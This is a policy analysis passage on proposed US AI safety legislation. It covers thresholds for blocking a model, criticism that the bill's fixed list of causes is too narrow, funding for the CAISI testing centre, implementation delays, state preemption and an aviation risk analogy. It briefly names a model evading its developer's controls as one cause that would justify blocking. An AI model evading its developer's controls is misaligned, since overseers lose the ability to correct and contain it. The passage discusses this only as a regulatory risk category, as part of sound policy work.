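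Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which would put the threshold for blocking a model into law. The risk would have to exceed the limits mentioned earlier (50 people or $1 billion) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

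Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The bill's fixed list of causes supports his criticism. If a faulty update to a widely used model threatened $5 billion in mistaken payments, the government apparently couldn't block it, because the model would not be evading anyone's controls. The fixed list protects developers from arbitrary decisions, which matters given the complaints about export controls, but a right of appeal could also protect them without excluding whole categories of harm.

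A regulator given the job would still need a way to measure the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. Funding is another constraint. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a draft bill from June would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, up from its current $15 million.

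A regulator can at least revise its thresholds without waiting for a new law. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the rate the UN panel reported, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle would grow 6-fold to 23-fold in that time. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, so the regulator could still block a model it already knew to be dangerous.

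States also want a say. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and its sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would replace. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. States could therefore still act when Congress is too lenient, though a developer that sells nationwide may have to satisfy several sets of rules.

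Part of this dispute comes from treating a threshold as a single decision when it involves two. Elected officials should decide how much risk the public should accept in return for a system's benefits, because that is a political question. Which tests could show that a system stays below that level is a technical question that independent experts are better placed to answer, with evidence from developers.

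Officials could still choose a limit that no test can confirm. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that confirming this by testing alone would take one aircraft about 115,000 years. Manufacturers can meet the limit because engineers understand the critical systems almost completely. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so a legislature that copied the aviation limit would require evidence that developers can't produce.
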